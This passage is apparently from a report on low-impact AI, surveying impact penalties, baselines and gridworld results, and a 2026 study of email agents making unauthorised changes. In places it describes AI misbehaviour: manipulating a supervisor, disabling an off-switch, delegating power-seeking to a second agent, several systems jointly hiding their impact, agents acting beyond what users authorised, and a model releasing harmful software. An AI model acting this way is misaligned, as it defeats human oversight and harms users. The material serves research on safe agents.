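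The formula also has a weakness, because adding unrelated, unpredictable features to the list lowers R. V covers all the features together, so each v is a complete combination of values. Suppose the list also includes ten coin tosses. A hit on region 3 together with one particular series of tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if the system steers the hurricane there, and 1 in 10,240 otherwise. R falls from 0.9 to less than 0.001, although the system did the same thing. A list of a billion features would include many that are as hard to predict as a coin toss. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as only one possibility and mention that softer versions might work.

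Comparing the features one at a time avoids this but can miss small risks spread across many people. Suppose the system releases a poison that gives each of 1,000 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. No one's chance of dying changes by more than 0.001, so R is only 0.001, yet the poison causes one death on average. To account for this harm, the measure has to include totals, such as the expected number of deaths.

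Measuring only totals can also miss harmful effects. In another of Filan's cases, the system engulfs industrial countries in hurricanes to stop them emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. The number of hurricanes worldwide stays the same, so counting them does not reveal the problem, but forecasting them region by region does.

Someone still has to decide which features and totals to include. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a system that works out that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass moved, killing everyone on Earth is trivial by comparison. They conclude that a useful measure has to reflect what people care about, which designers had hoped to avoid specifying. This is a smaller problem if the aim is only to stop a system from taking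 over the world. The measure could then include how fast Jupiter's moon Io rotates, even though few people care about it, because a system that could change it would have to be immensely powerful.

### A breakfast that decides an election

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a system that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of that, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many trivial things could have swung an election that close. Their measure gives the same result, with R equal to 0, if the system can't tell how either breakfast would affect the vote.

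In Filan's version, the results are known. Without the system, the voter would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, but if he eats them he will vote for Bob, and his vote decides the election. Serving biscuits therefore raises the probability that Bob wins from 0 to 1, so R is 1. Filan notes that impact measures typically lead the system to serve apricots.

Filan reads Armstrong and Levinstein as favouring biscuits even in this case, and isn't sure they are right. A system that is allowed to settle many close calls can strongly influence how the world develops. If it cooked for the deciding voter in 100 elections, it could pick 100 winners without doing anything more unusual than serving biscuits. Serving apricots also settles the election, but with the same result as if the system had not been there.

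Filan adds a variation from Armstrong in which only the AI system can make the breakfast that would change the vote, because no human cook could make one as good. Filan's instinct is that the system should serve a normal breakfast. If so, he thinks, it should probably have served apricots in the first case. This is persuasive if the system can foresee the result, but if it can't, neither breakfast changes its forecast, so there is no disagreement to settle.

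### The half-built power plant

R also depends on the baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* shows its drawback with an example in which sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for changes from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

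Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which the system never acts, avoids this because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it over the edge. In the baseline the vase is broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Filan gives a similar case in which a system paints a car pink as instructed, then tricks the owner into not noticing.

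The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. The agent is therefore penalized for rescuing the vase only once, when it earns the reward, and has no reason to put it back. This baseline fails in Filan's example of a nuclear plant. A system has built most of a plant, which will soon start running, but hasn't yet added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will release dangerous radiation. Adding the safety features would therefore make a big difference compared with doing nothing, so the penalty discourages it. The penalty can also be too weak. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

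In both cases, the measure scores a step by a continuation that nobody intends to follow, such as the builder stopping halfway. With the never-acting baseline, the incentive to restore the baseline, which led to the smashed vase, would here prevent a disaster: the builder would add the safety features, because a world without the plant has no radiation leak.

Naiff and Goel accept that a system should undo some of its effects. A robot that opens the door to fetch the groceries should close it again. Undoing a change made long ago is riskier, because people may have come to rely on it. As a compromise, they suggest that the system choose a course of action for a fixed period and compare it with doing nothing for that period. If the period covers the entire construction job, the system compares a safe plant with no plant. Effects that appear after the period ends can still escape the penalty.

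No choice of baseline stops a system from manipulating its supervisor to avoid a high-impact instruction it foresees. In another of Filan's cases, the system predicts that its supervisor will probably ask it to cause an ice age the next day. It can reduce its future impact by manipulating her into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. As far as Filan knew in 2019, a system using any published method would do this unless its designers added something to prevent it.

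### Keeping other goals within reach

Two measures from 2018 and 2019 look at what an agent could still do afterwards, and leave the state of the world itself aside. *Penalizing side effects* proposes relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about and b is the baseline state. In the simplest version, reach(s, y) is the probability that the agent can ever get from s to y. Another version also lowers this value the longer the agent would take to get there.

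Suppose a world has ten states, and the agent could reach all of them from the baseline. If it pushes a box aside and can still reach nine, the penalty is 0.1. If it pushes the box into a corner, where nothing can move it, and can reach only four, the penalty is 0.6. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave both moves the maximum penalty, because even when the agent can push the box back, it ends up on the wrong side of the box.

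The researchers tested the measure in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The table gives results for the version that accounts for travel time. A score of 1 means ideal behaviour, and 0 means the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

| Gridworld | No penalty | Starting state | Never acting | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the belt | 0.8 | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
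| Vase on the belt | 0.98 | Near 1 | 0 | Near 1 |
| Box near a corner | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

In two of the three worlds, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. The stepwise baseline passed every test, but none of them resembles the half-built power plant. The researchers also tuned the penalty's strength separately for each world and gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

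Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. With r for the ordinary reward and Qᵢ for the best total the agent could then get if it pursued extra goal i, each action scores

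r(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / ΣQᵢ(s, wait)

Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent waits. If pushing a crate into a corner cuts one of them to 4, that is a change of 6 out of a total of 20, so the fraction is 0.3. It would also be 0.3 if the push raised one of them to 16. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

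The researchers picked the extra goals at random, without telling the agent what counted as a side effect. Even so, the full method passed all five of their gridworld tests.

| Test: the agent should not … | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability, never-acting baseline | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
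| Disable its off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stop a pallet that is none of its business | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Their own method used 30 extra goals by default, but five goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. They take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve many others.

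Whether the agent disabled the switch depended on how far ahead it looked. Suppose it has two steps in which to disable the switch, and its only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with each step counting 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is the difference, 1. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch. The full version considered what would happen if it kept doing nothing, so it compared staying on with being shut down, and it left the switch alone.

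These worlds are tiny, and nothing in them is chaotic, so the results don't show how well either measure would work with real weather. *Penalizing side effects* acknowledges that its exact formula, which compares every pair of states, is impractical in anything more complex. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can avoid a penalty for gaining power by building a second agent to gain it instead, because both formulas measure only what the first agent can do. A penalty for losing abilities can't be avoided this way.

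### How strong should the penalty be?

Turner and colleagues found that with λ above 1 their agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could no longer achieve any of the extra goals. This made the fraction 1 and the score for finishing 1 − λ, which is negative. When λ was very small, side effects returned. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

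Armstrong and Levinstein had considered the same procedure for μ and thought it didn't seem especially safe. A designer might lower μ a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction might make the system dangerous without any useful stage in between. A safe setting may not exist. If people notice that the system has done anything at all, the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI research, and the system may be able to foresee this.

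One proposal is to exempt the one effect the designer wants. Suppose the system recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its advice if it is never switched on. A year later, the system's owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The impact measure R then compares only worlds in which they announce that it did. The system is allowed to raise the chance of picking the winner well above 1 in 1,000, but the rest of the world must look as it would if a random choice had happened to win.

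Armstrong and Levinstein propose deflecting an asteroid with a laser aimed by two AI systems. One calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is off, so it predicts that the laser will miss and that its own answer will change nothing. Together, their answers aim the laser so that it hits the asteroid. This works only if neither system can detect that the other is running. Several systems could also do great harm in this way while each measures its own impact as almost nothing, which Armstrong and Levinstein list among the unsolved problems. They suggest making each system indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch.

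*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a more recent method, which replaces the Qᵢ with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. The method raises the penalty's strength, λ, after each action that turns out badly and lowers it after each one that doesn't. If the target is one bad outcome in 20, a bad outcome raises λ by 19 times as much as a good one lowers it. In the paper's tests on coding tasks and text adventure games, the rate of bad outcomes came close to the target. But the method can't correct for harm that nobody detects.

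### Agents with access to an inbox

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a simpler standard to language-model agents that handle email and calendars, checking each change an agent makes against a list of the changes its user authorised. If a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment counts as an unauthorised change. The check doesn't require predicting a change's consequences, so it can be used even when chaos makes them unpredictable.

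The researchers gave 201 office tasks to 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which is now its maker's newest model. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, and in about half of those runs someone outside the workspace could see the change. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of their tasks. The rate was about twice as high when the object of the task belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another program, as when the object stood largely alone or mainly involved outside recipients.

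The models did worst on ambiguous requests. A user might ask the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when Alice has sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8 per cent of the time. On the other tasks, they made unauthorised changes in 8.4 per cent of runs.

The paper also reports that 12.8 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. That figure overstates how often an agent completes its task but also makes an unauthorised change, because ambiguous tasks had no goal to meet and automatically counted as successful. Without them, the figure is 4.1 per cent. The test also does not measure harm. The user might welcome the extra comment on the ticket, and an email she authorised could still do great damage.

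Asking first keeps the user's options open, and it needn't interrupt her often. In the run of 98 actions in the previous section, only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace, so a rule to ask before such changes would have led to two questions. Suppose each question takes her a minute, and a message to the wrong person would take her an hour to sort out. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of such a mistake is more than 1 in 60 and she would spot the mistake when asked. But she can only tell the agent what she wants, and her permission doesn't make a message's effects more predictable if neither of them can foresee them.

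Training an agent to ask for clarification has proved difficult. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the name was ambiguous and the task was new to them. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that models have to learn to ask from examples of people clarifying vague requests.

It also describes guards that operate outside the model. Progent limits each tool call to the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Such guards have an advantage over leaving the model to decide when to ask. A guard that blocked every public release would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from releasing its harmful software, even though the model believed everything was simulated.
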